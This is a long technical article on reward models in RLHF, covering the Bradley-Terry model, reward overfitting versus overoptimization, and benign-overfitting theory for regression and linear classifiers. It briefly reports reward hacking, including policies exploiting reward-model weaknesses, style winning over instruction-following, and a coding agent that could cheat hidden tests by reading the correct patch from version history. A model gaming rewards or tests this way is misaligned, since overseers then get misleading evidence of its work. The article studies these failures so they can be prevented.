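# When reward models overfit preference data harmlessly and when it drives reward hacking

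## How reward models are trained and the two ways they fail

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it on preference data, meaning records of which of two responses an annotator preferred. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is popular because most people can pick the better of two summaries, while few can write an ideal one and nobody can write a program that recognizes one.

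The recorded choices contain mistakes and disagreements, and a large model can learn those too. Newer theory on benign overfitting describes conditions in which a model fits every wrong label in its training data and still predicts new cases about as well as any model could, whereas textbook statistics treats a model that has memorized errors as a bad one. Whether this result carries over to reward models is less clear, because they are used for more than prediction, and another system will search for outputs they score highly.

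Developers now use learned reward models alongside simpler graders. When a program can grade the output, by checking a math answer or running a test suite, they mostly use the program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible and reserving learned rewards for cases like open-ended helpfulness. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also lists aesthetics and creativity as cases for learned rewards. Some training runs combine the two methods, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests mixtures in which a rule scores the math prompts and a reward model scores the chat prompts. Current systems still depend on learned rewards. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on a family of open models from NVIDIA, describes a chat model trained primarily by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data.

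The reward model in that system is generative, meaning it is a language model that reasons in text about the responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which this design generalizes better than the older one, which outputs only a number. But NVIDIA observes in its 2026 technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that substantial failures remain even with generative reward models. The theory deals with the older design, which researchers still train; *RRC* (2026) compares both kinds on the same 40,500 labeled comparisons.

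"Reward hacking" can also mean exploiting a flaw in a grader that people wrote, a use common in news about coding agents. In the same report, NVIDIA describes a software-engineering model that earned its reward by passing hidden tests. The agent could have cheated by reading the correct patch in the project's version history, so the engineers deleted the later history and blocked the commands that would download it again. This kind of grader involves no annotators or noisy labels, so a theory about fitting noisy labels doesn't apply.

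### From one choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source because such things change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, a, to the Zuma answer, b. The training data contains the prompt, the two texts and the preference for a, but no grade or reason.

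Getting from such records to scores takes an assumption about how choices depend on quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the true qualities of the two answers, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Because the formula allows for noise, roughly one annotator in eight will still pick Zuma when the Ramaphosa answer is better by 2, and wrong choices are most common when the scores are close. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and comparisons can't reveal an absolute level of quality.

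Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions this requires. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution and is drawn independently for every comparison. This last assumption is strong. Annotators who share a preference for confident prose violate it, and collecting more of their choices will not average out that preference.

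Preference labels are noisy in practice, even when they are collected carefully. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of the whole pipeline at OpenAI on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained and monitored their labelers closely. Even so, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On summaries of news articles, which the team used to test how well its models carried over to new material, labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. If two people drawn from the same pool agree on 66.9% of pairs, a single person's choice can match the pool's majority view on at most about 79% of them. At least a fifth of such labels therefore go against the majority, and a model that reproduces every label has fitted a good deal of noise.

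Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the logistic loss is

loss = -log(1/(1 + exp(-(r(chosen) - r(rejected)))))

where r now stands for the model's own score. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The pressure on the gap equals the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice: 0.12 in the second case and 0.88 in the third. This is how noise gets in. Once the model has the general pattern right, the comparisons that push hardest are the ones that contradict the pattern, and many of those are annotators' errors. The loss also never reaches zero, so even a correctly ranked pair keeps pushing its two scores apart.

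The scorer itself is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number. Write φ(a) for the list of features that the network computes from the prompt and answer a (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). If those features stay fixed and only the last layer learns, the score is a weighted sum, r(a) = w·φ(a), and the gap between two answers is

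r(a) - r(b) = w·(φ(a) - φ(b))

The quality of each answer is no longer a separate unknown. Each comparison becomes a single vector of feature differences with a label for which side won, and training is ordinary logistic regression on those vectors. Sun and colleagues note that statisticians made this reduction in 1973. It also helps with sparse data. A typical response appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate its quality on its own, but comparisons of other responses provide information about the features they share.

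This reduction makes it possible to apply benign-overfitting theory, which is mostly about linear prediction and classification. If there are at least as many features as comparisons and the difference vectors are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, even random ones, some w reproduces them. A last layer with 4,096 weights does not meet that condition on 40,500 comparisons. However, training a full reward model usually updates all of its billions of weights, so the features change during training. The linear case is a simplified model of this process, and how well it matches is an empirical question.

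### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the reference policy (the language model before any optimization) and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reference policy answers Zuma half the time and Ramaphosa, the correct answer, half the time, and the reward model scores Ramaphosa higher. With n = 4, best-of-n returns Zuma only if all four samples are Zuma, so it returns Ramaphosa 15 times in 16. If the reward model had learned the pair backwards, best-of-n would return Zuma 15 times in 16.

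Researchers measure how far this moves the policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They sample responses from the new policy, divide each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference policy gives an answer one time in a thousand and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, many papers report log(n) - (n-1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when every response is improbable, as with long texts, but can be far off otherwise. In the two-answer example with n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true divergence is 0.46. As n grows, the formula's value rises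 without limit, while the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

The alternative is to change the policy's weights by reinforcement learning. Here developers subtract a KL penalty from the score and maximize

average score - β × KL(policy, reference policy)

with β setting the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(score/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With a score gap of 2 and β = 1, the Ramaphosa answer goes from 50% to 88%. At β = 0.5 it reaches 98%. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows what the training is aiming for. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for their penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason concedes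 that the scores are trustworthy only near the training data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sets a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The policy maximizes the score subject to a divergence of at most K nats, so K directly measures how hard the score has been optimized.

### Two failures that can come apart

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) distinguishes reward overfitting from reward overoptimization. Reward overfitting happens while the reward model trains, when its loss on held-out comparisons gets worse as its loss on the training comparisons improves. Reward overoptimization happens afterwards, as the policy is optimized to increase the reward model's score (the proxy reward), and the true quality of its answers (the gold reward) first rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model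 Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the two rewards diverge.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization by what is measured. In overfitting, training and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy turns out to be the wrong target. Lambert also lists overfitting of the reward model among the possible causes of overoptimization, but says it is an open question which errors in the process are to blame.

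A small example from Zhu and colleagues shows both failures at once. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the data compare the first answer with the second a thousand times but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that single comparison comes out wrong with probability 0.27. When it does, the logistic loss keeps falling as the third answer's score rises. The fully trained model gives the third answer an infinite lead, which no finite KL penalty can offset, so the policy ends up always giving an answer whose true reward is zero. How bad the overfitting looks depends on the metric. On fresh comparisons from the same source, the model misorders about one pair in a thousand, so its accuracy is nearly perfect, but its held-out logistic loss is infinite. Real training stops well before this limit, often after a single pass through the data.

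Overfitting can also leave the policy unharmed. Suppose a reward model trains for too long and all its score gaps double, but the order of the answers stays the same. If the original gaps were about right, its held-out loss gets worse because it is overconfident on every pair where annotators disagree. Best-of-n still returns the same answers, since it uses only the order. Under a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The policy then moves further than its developers intended, but they can undo this by doubling β. Even mistakes in the order can be harmless if they fall among poor answers that the optimizer would never select.

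The reverse case is more worrying because the usual check, held-out accuracy, misses it. Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the reference policy has some odd property, and the reward model wrongly scores such responses above everything else. About one in 5,000 held-out comparisons includes such a response, so the error can lower accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. But best-of-10,000 sampling draws at least one of these responses 63% of the time, and whenever it does, it selects one of them. This error doesn't require overfitting, since the reward model may have had no data on the odd property. Aouad and colleagues cite a related result in which the fitted reward converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, yet a policy trained on it can still fail.

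*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and considers a reward model that never scores a worse answer above a better one. This is more realistic than it sounds, since the best models now agree with annotated preferences on 94% of RewardBench, a standard test, and on 84% of its successor. Such a model can still give different scores to equally good answers. When a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular (and imperfect) reward model gave -1.3 to Novak Djokovic and -15.4 to Juan Sebastián Cabal, who was also correct, having won the men's doubles. If the differences follow something easy to learn, such as style, a policy in training can learn the style and neglect the substance. In the paper's experiments, adding a spurious style reward to a reward for following instructions had this effect, and the policy favored style and followed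 instructions less well. The damage comes from what the policy learns across many prompts, so best-of-n would avoid it, because a scorer that never misorders unequal answers always returns one of the best in the sample.

A reward model can therefore predict preferences well and still lead to a bad policy, or have a worse held-out loss and still lead to a good one. This raises two questions about a reward model that orders every training comparison as the annotator recorded it, including the wrong choices. First, when will it order new pairs from the same source correctly about as often as the best possible model would? Second, if a policy maximizes the model's score while staying within K nats of the reference policy, when will the true quality of its answers not decline as K grows?

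## How a perfect fit to noisy data can still predict well

Prediction is easiest to analyze when annotators report numbers. Suppose each annotator reports how much better the first of two answers is, instead of picking one, and this number equals the true gap in quality plus a random error. Training a reward model's last layer is then linear regression, where the input x is the vector of feature differences and the label y is the reported gap. Real preference labels are binary choices and need a further argument, but linear regression is enough to show how wrong labels can do so little damage.

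In 2017, researchers challenged the textbook view of memorized errors. They trained image classifiers to fit every training label, including many they had deliberately made wrong, and the classifiers still predicted fairly well on new images. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in the simplest setting where it might.

### The smallest weights that fit every label

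Suppose a training set has n examples with p features each, and every feature averages zero across the examples. The covariance is the p-by-p matrix whose entries are the average products of each pair of features. Its diagonal holds each feature's variance, and the other entries show which features rise and fall together. The axes of feature space can be rotated so that all the correlations disappear. The variances along the new axes are the eigenvalues of the covariance, written λ1, λ2, λ3 and so on from largest to smallest. In preference data, answer length might dominate a direction with a large eigenvalue, because paired answers differ a lot in length. A rare turn of phrase would lie in directions with tiny eigenvalues.

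If p exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit all the labels. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Suppose there is a single example with features 3 and 1 and label 10. The weights (0, 10) fit it, and so do (3.33, 0), but the smallest weights that fit are (3, 1), which match the example's own features. With more examples the solution is likewise a combination of the training inputs. If the matrix X has the inputs as its rows, the weights are

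θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Gradient descent on squared error finds this solution without a penalty on large weights, provided the weights start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only one weight vector built this way fits every label.

Bartlett and colleagues measure the harm by the excess error, which is the average squared difference, on new inputs, between the model's prediction and that of the best linear rule. This excludes noise in the new labels, which no model can predict. Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero as n grows, even though the model reproduces every training label.

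### Two effective ranks and a bound

Everything depends on how the variance is distributed over the directions. Call the first k directions the head and the rest the tail. Two numbers describe the tail:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + ...) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + ...)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + ...)

Both are effective ranks, which count directions with less weight on those with little variance. If the tail has m directions of equal variance, both equal m. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, r_k is 2 and R_k is 3 for every k, even with infinitely many directions. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k^2.

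Bartlett and colleagues end the head at k*, the first k at which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, give a version of the theorem's conditions whose truth in the limit does not depend on b.

With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the excess error is then at most

signal distortion + noise variance × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

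Signal distortion is the error that would occur even with perfect labels, because n examples don't determine p weights. The rest of the error comes from fitting the noise. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the expected excess error is at least a constant times the same noise term. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the error never drops below a constant times the noise variance. So a minimum-norm fit absorbs noise harmlessly if and only if k* is much smaller than n and R_k* is much larger than n.

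### Where the noise goes

An example with round numbers shows how this works. Let there be 1,000 training examples with noise of variance 1. Ten directions have variance 1 each, and a million tail directions have variances that sum to 10, so each has a variance of 0.00001. For k below 10, r_k is at most 20, far too small to count as a tail for 1,000 examples. At k = 10 it jumps to a million. So k* is 10, R_k* is also a million, and ignoring constants the noise term is

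10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011

The model has reproduced every annotator's error in full, and its predictions on new inputs are worse by about 1% of the noise variance.

Most of that 1% would be there without overfitting, since ordinary regression on ten features would also have an error of 10/1,000. Ten head weights can't reproduce 1,000 independent errors. They fit only the small part of the noise that correlates by chance with the ten head features, so the tail has to fit the rest.

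Each example has its own tail part, a vector of a million small numbers whose squared length is close to 10, the sum of the tail variances. The tail parts of two different examples barely overlap. Their inner product averages zero and is typically about 0.01 in size, a thousandth of the squared length. R_k measures how small this overlap is relative to the squared length. It is the square of the average squared length (100) divided by the average squared inner product (0.0001), which gives a million.

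Suppose one annotator's number is too high by e. To reproduce it, the model can add that example's tail part, multiplied by e/10, to its weights. This moves the prediction for that example by e, but moves the prediction for any other example by only about e/1,000 because the overlap is small. The minimum-norm interpolator does approximately this for all 1,000 errors at once.

A new input's tail part overlaps slightly with each of the 1,000 training examples, and each stored error shifts the prediction by about a thousandth of the error's size. The shifts have random signs, so they mostly cancel. Their squares add up to 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, which is n/R_k*.

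With only 5,000 tail directions of the same total variance, the squared lengths are still 10, but the typical overlap is 0.14. Each stored error therefore moves a new prediction by 1.4% of the error's size, and the squares of these fractions add up to 0.2 across the examples. The noise term becomes 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, about 19 times its earlier value. The model fits the labels as easily as before, because there are still five times as many tail directions as examples, but the errors affect new predictions more because they are spread over fewer directions.

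*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) emphasizes that the evenness of the tail also matters. A large effective rank means that the small eigenvalues are roughly equal, so the effect of fitting noise spreads over many directions. In the earlier example with a million tail directions, if a hundred of them held half of the total variance, each of those hundred would have variance 0.05. That is too large to count as part of the tail, so k* would rise from 10 to 110. The noise term would become 0.111, ten times its earlier value, even though the number of directions and the total variance are unchanged.

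### What happens to the signal

A tail large enough to make fitting the noise harmless could also keep the model from learning the signal. With a million directions that all have variance 1, and so no head, the noise term for 1,000 examples is only 0.001. But the model fits the true pattern the same way it fits the errors, one example at a time, and recovers only about a thousandth of that pattern on a new input. Overfitting the noise does no harm here, but the model predicts roughly zero for every new input. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about equal variances for a whole family of norms in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*. In the regime they study, their conditions guarantee benign overfitting only if the signal shrinks to zero.

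In the original example, the fit preserves the signal because head features can fit it with little squared weight. One weight of size 1 on a head feature produces the right effect on all 1,000 examples. Producing the same effect through the tail requires fitting each example separately, which takes a hundred times as much squared weight.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) made this precise in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*. Ridge regression, the standard remedy for overfitting, adds a penalty on squared weights to the training error. They showed that the tail's total variance acts like such a penalty, even when the training has none. In the example, the penalty is 10 and a head feature's total squared size over the training set is 1,000, so the model multiplies a head weight by 1,000/1,010, shrinking it by about 1%. If the true weights have a squared length of 1, all in the head, the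 squared error from this shrinkage is about 0.0001. The first bound by Bartlett and colleagues allowed about 0.14 for the same problem. With a large enough tail, the built-in penalty can be too strong, and Tsigler and Bartlett found cases where a negative ridge penalty improves predictions by undoing part of it.

The model learns almost none of the signal that lies in the tail. If the true rule depends on one of the million tail features, the model learns about a thousandth of that feature's weight. This adds little to the average error because the feature hardly varies from one input to the next. A reward model in this regime would barely learn a quality that few of its training pairs differ in, and the omission would hardly raise its average error.

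The length of the weight vector also helps explain the result. For Gaussian data with noise of variance 1, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that fitting the noise adds at most about √(n/total tail variance) to that length. In the example, this is √(1,000/10) = 10, while the true weights have length 1. Measured by length, most of the learned weight vector is therefore noise. That part does little harm because a typical new input has almost no component along it.

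Koehler and colleagues then bounded the error of every perfect fit whose weights have length at most B. Ignoring corrections that vanish when n and the effective ranks are large, the total error, including noise, is at most B² times the tail variance divided by n. With B = 11 this gives 1.21, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. The bound therefore allows 0.21 of excess error, much more than 0.011, but it also covers solutions other than the exact minimum, and real training may not reach that minimum.

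### Why the number of features has to grow

How often do data have a tail like this? Bartlett and colleagues considered two cases and got very different answers.

First, suppose the inputs have infinitely many features and the covariance stays fixed while the number of examples grows. Let the eigenvalues fall as

λ_k = k^(-a) × ln(k+1)^(-b)

where b is now an exponent. They proved that such a covariance is benign only if a = 1 and b is greater than 1. If a is less than 1, or if a = 1 and b is at most 1, the variances have an infinite sum and the setting makes no sense. If a is greater than 1, the tail falls off too fast. With a = 2 and b = 0, for example, r_k is roughly k, so it reaches a multiple of n only when k does. The head then contains as many directions as there are examples, k*/n never shrinks, and neither does the damage from the noise.

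Benign overfitting is rare with a fixed covariance, and even when the eigenvalues allow it, the noise term shrinks slowly. At a = 1, the head has about n/ln n directions and both parts of the noise term shrink like 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the noise term. Adamczak and colleagues find the same logarithmic rate.

Benign overfitting becomes much more common when the number of features, p, is finite but grows faster than n. Exponentially decaying eigenvalues would rule it out on their own, but adding a little independent noise of equal variance to all p features can make it possible. Bartlett and colleagues proved that overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. The worked example is close to this case.

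The odd last condition arises because the tail's total variance determines where the head ends. A direction belongs to the head if its variance exceeds roughly that total divided by n, the number of examples. Suppose the head eigenvalues fall like e^(-k) and there are 1,000 examples. If the tail's total is 10, the head ends after about five directions. If the total were e^(-1000), the head would include about 1,007 directions, which is more than the number of examples, and the tail could not absorb the noise harmlessly.

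Slowly falling eigenvalues also qualify if there are finitely many of them. Suppose λ_k = k^(-0.4) and the number of features is n^1.3, or about 8,000 for 1,000 examples. The conditions of Adamczak and colleagues then hold, and up to logarithmic factors the excess error falls at least as fast as about n^(-0.22). At that rate, going from a thousand examples to a million cuts the excess error to less than a quarter. With more than about n^1.67 features, however, the total tail variance outgrows n, and the built-in penalty overwhelms the signal.

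Adding features to a model is usually safe by this measure, but not always. Liu and Xia showed that if the covariance of each of two sets of inputs meets their version of the effective-rank conditions, so does the covariance of the joined set, however the two sets correlate. But a problem can be benign without meeting those conditions because of where its signal lies. They constructed two such problems, with the same labels, where each set of inputs alone gives a vanishing error but the joined set does not.

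Training only a reward model's last layer does not meet the requirement for far more features than examples, because that layer is too small. The requirement can be met only by counting all of the network's weights. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models in all their weights. In that case, the eigenvalues can fall slowly, and the dimension is huge but finite, as the theory requires. Bartlett and colleagues discuss this case but do not claim that the theorem applies, because the inputs to the linear model violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

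### What the theorem assumes

The violated assumption is that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent random components. Tsigler and Bartlett later allowed dependent components, but for a fit without a penalty they must guarantee in some other way that the examples' tail parts are long enough and don't overlap too much. Bartlett and colleagues also assume that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. In *Benign overfitting without concentration*, Shang (2021) gave a sufficient condition for benign overfitting when the inputs have more extreme values. For the noise, Adamczak and colleagues need only a bounded fourth moment.

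The assumptions about the noise matter more for preference data. Each label's error must average zero at every input and be independent of the errors on other examples. The example relied on both conditions. Because of them, the stored errors had no pattern that the ten head features could pick up, so almost all of the noise went into the tail. If annotators instead systematically overrate long answers, their error follows length, which is a head feature, and the model learns it as signal. A larger tail doesn't prevent this. The excess error doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is measured against the best predictor of the labels, which also overrates long answers.

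New inputs must also come from the same distribution as the training data. The errors in the example cancelled because the new input's tail part was as small and as random as those in the training set. If an input resembled one training example in its tail directions, its score would include almost all of the annotator's error on that example. A much larger tail part would amplify all of the stored errors. Such inputs almost never occur in ordinary prediction, but a policy trained to raise the score changes which inputs the reward model receives.

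Finally, the best prediction of the label must be a linear function of the features, and training must minimize squared error. Bartlett and colleagues listed other loss functions, best predictions that are nonlinear in the features, and perfect fits other than the minimum-norm one as open problems.

### Other optimizers and other data

The last of these problems matters in practice because most large models aren't trained with plain gradient descent. Adam and Muon, two widely used optimizers, measure the size of a step differently and so favor different solutions. In some regimes, Adam selects the perfect fit whose largest weight is as small as possible, instead of the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Results for such norms held almost only for Gaussian inputs until September 2026, when *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir) removed that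 restriction.

Their result covers the ℓp norms, which add up the p-th powers of the absolute weights, for every p above 1. (This p is unrelated to the number of features. The sum of squares corresponds to p = 2, and the largest weight to p = ∞.) The features must be independent, with extreme values about as rare as under a bell curve, but they can otherwise have any distribution. For simplicity, the tail features all have the same variance and the signal lies entirely in the head. With p = 2, overfitting is then benign if

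total tail variance ≪ n ≪ number of tail directions

along with a head that is small compared with n. This agrees with what Bartlett and colleagues found to be necessary and sufficient. In the example, the three numbers are 10, 1,000 and a million.

The proof uses the same split between head and tail. Barzilai and Shamir fix the head weights and ask how large the tail weights must be to fit the remaining error. For Gaussian inputs, the required size depends almost entirely on the sum of the squared errors, so the best head weights are close to an ordinary least-squares fit, which recovers the signal. For other distributions, they use a version of the central limit theorem. Each constraint on the tail weights involves a sum over many examples, and such sums are approximately Gaussian as long as no single example dominates.

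With p = 1, both the argument and its conclusion fail. This norm, the sum of absolute weights, is popular because it favors solutions with few nonzero weights, and earlier work had shown that minimizing it leads to benign overfitting on suitable Gaussian data. Barzilai and Shamir replaced the Gaussian features with coin flips that have the same variances, and made the number of features exponential in n. In their construction, with probability at least one in five, the excess error is at least the noise variance times ln(n)/9, so it grows with more data. With that many coin-flip features, every possible pattern of signs across the training examples is likely to appear as some feature. The total absolute weight needed to fit the remaining errors then depends only on the largest one, so a single bad label can move the head weights away from their true values. Similarly, in a small experiment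 with 75 noisy points from a cosine wave and 2,000 cosine features, they found that the p = 1 fit was clearly worse than those for p = 2 and p = ∞.

Adamczak and colleagues (October 2026) cover all norms with finite p above 1 and allow noise with more extreme values. They also show that, for p between 1 and 2, values closer to 1 require data whose eigenvalues fall more slowly and a model with more features.

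At p = ∞, the case most relevant to Adam, the condition is much stricter because the total tail variance must be small even after multiplying it by the number of tail directions. In the example, that product is 10 million, but it should be far below 1,000. This norm measures only the largest weight, so a million small tail weights give the same norm as one of that size. The tail can therefore fit the signal as well as the noise with a small norm. With these numbers, the steps of Barzilai and Shamir's proof give a weight of about 0.02 to a head feature whose true weight is 1. This solution would lose almost all of the signal, whereas gradient descent had an excess error near 0.01 on the same data and labels. For the condition to hold with a million tail directions, their total variance would have to be far below 0.001, compared with far below 1,000 for gradient descent.

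## Why a classifier can fit flipped choices and still rank correctly

Real annotators usually pick a winner. If the label is +1 when the first answer wins and -1 when the second does, the regression theorem no longer applies, because the average label is not a linear function of the features. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it is 0.76 for a quality gap of 2 and only 0.96 for a gap of 4. Unlike squared error, the logistic loss has no finite minimizer once the model can fit every choice. But a classifier only has to get the sign of each gap right, and a memorized error can change a gap considerably without changing its sign.

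The theorems below are about linear classifiers in general, not preference data specifically. They apply to a reward model's last layer if each example is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Fitting a comparison then means giving its difference vector a positive score.

### Why the weights never stop growing

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the model scores the chosen answer higher in every training comparison. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out the direction in which the weights grow.

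Once the gaps are large, each comparison's effect on the weights is proportional to about e^(-gap). If two comparisons have gaps of 5 and 6, the first has 2.7 times the effect of the second. When the weights have grown fourfold, the gaps are 20 and 24, and the first has 55 times the effect. Eventually only the comparisons with the smallest gaps affect the direction of the weights. That direction therefore approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training comparison a gap of at least 1.

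The weights turn toward the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps of gradient descent, the loss has fallen like 1/t, but the distance from that direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it takes the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. This result is specific to gradient descent. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam ended up with a different direction.

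### A signal part and a memorized part

The maximum-margin classifier has no general formula, which makes it harder to analyze than the minimum-norm interpolator. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty for difference vectors that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that each vector's overlaps with all the others, added together, are small compared with its own squared length.

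The maximum-margin weights are a sum of the training vectors with nonnegative coefficients, and a coefficient can be positive only if that comparison's gap is exactly 1. With so little overlap, each gap comes almost entirely from the comparison's own coefficient. A coefficient of zero would leave the gap far below the required 1, so every coefficient must be positive and every gap must be exactly 1. If the vectors have similar lengths, the coefficients are therefore about equal, and the classifier is close to a plain sum of the training vectors.

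Let μ be the average feature difference between the better and the worse answer. When the annotator chose correctly, the training vector is μ plus a random part z. When the choice was flipped, it is -μ plus a random part. With C correct choices and N flipped ones, the sum is

w = (C - N) μ + (z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_n)

The first term is the signal, which the flipped choices weaken but don't reverse. The second is the memorized part. It contains the random part of each training comparison, so it adds the full squared length of that random part to the comparison's gap. As in regression, a new pair barely overlaps with the memorized part, which therefore adds little to its gap.

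In an example with 1,000 comparisons, 20% of them flipped, C - N is 600. The random parts have 100,000 dimensions with variance 1 each, and μ has a squared length of 50. On a flipped training comparison, memorization contributes about 100,000 in favor of the recorded choice, and the signal contributes 600 × 50 = 30,000 against it. The net is about 70,000 in favor of the recorded choice, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label. Chance overlaps typically change this by about 10,900, which is too little to reverse the result.

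On a new pair, the signal still gives the better answer a lead of 30,000, while memorization adds only noise. Overlaps with the 1,000 stored random parts have a typical size of 10,000, and the new pair's own random part adds about 4,200 along the signal direction. Their squares add, so the combined noise is about 10,900. The classifier therefore misorders only about 0.3% of new pairs, even though it has memorized all 200 wrong choices. Its rankings would differ from about 20.2% of new labels from the same annotators, compared with 20% for a perfect ranker.

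This example uses the plain sum, and the true maximum-margin classifier does somewhat worse. The signal contributes about 0.2 to the required gap of 1 on correct choices and -0.2 on flipped ones, so memorization has to supply the remaining 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Flipped choices therefore get 1.5 times the weight of correct ones, which weakens the signal and raises the error on new pairs to about 1.7%.

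The proofs by Frei and colleagues require more dimensions than this, well above the square of the number of examples, which here is a million. In one of their settings, a single high-variance feature determines the true label, and up to 49% of the labels are flipped at random. If that feature's variance is large enough compared with the others, the error on new labels approaches the flip rate. They prove the same for certain two-layer neural networks, though fewer labels can be flipped. But in this regime these networks separate the classes with a linear rule, so the theorem gives little information about networks that learn more complicated rules.

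This kind of result requires many input dimensions. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* that with a single input feature, classifiers that fit noisy labels locally can't approach the best possible error.

Preference data can also violate near-orthogonality. If annotators compare answer a with both b and c, the two difference vectors share a's features. For unrelated answers with feature vectors of equal length, the inner product of the two difference vectors is half the squared length of either one. If the recorded choices put a above b, b above c and c above a, no scores can fit all three. Neither problem arises when each answer appears in only one comparison.

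### How strong the signal must be

The signal has to be weak enough to allow memorization. In the example, the plain sum stops fitting flipped choices when the squared length of μ exceeds about 167, because the signal then outweighs the memorized 100,000. But it also has to be strong enough to rank new pairs. At a squared length of 10, the signal on a new pair is 6,000 against noise of about 10,200. The sum would still fit every flipped choice, but it would misorder 28% of new pairs. For n comparisons and p dimensions of unit noise, the two conditions of Frei and colleagues are roughly

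√(p/n) ≪ squared length of μ ≪ p/n

In the example these three numbers are 10, 50 and 100, so it meets both conditions with little to spare.

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that the lower limit is enough for the maximum-margin classifier if there are enough dimensions. For Gaussian noise, p must be well above n². Overfitting is then benign if the length of μ is far above (p/n)^(1/4), which is the same lower limit, and not benign if the length stays at or below a constant multiple of that value. The sufficient condition also covers non-Gaussian noise and examples of very different lengths, but this requires more dimensions, up to about n³ if the noise is only known to have a bounded fourth moment.

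Above the old upper limit, a stronger signal stops helping. When the noise has equal variance in every direction, the excess error rises and falls with

flip rate × n/p + 1/|μ|² + p/(n|μ|⁴)

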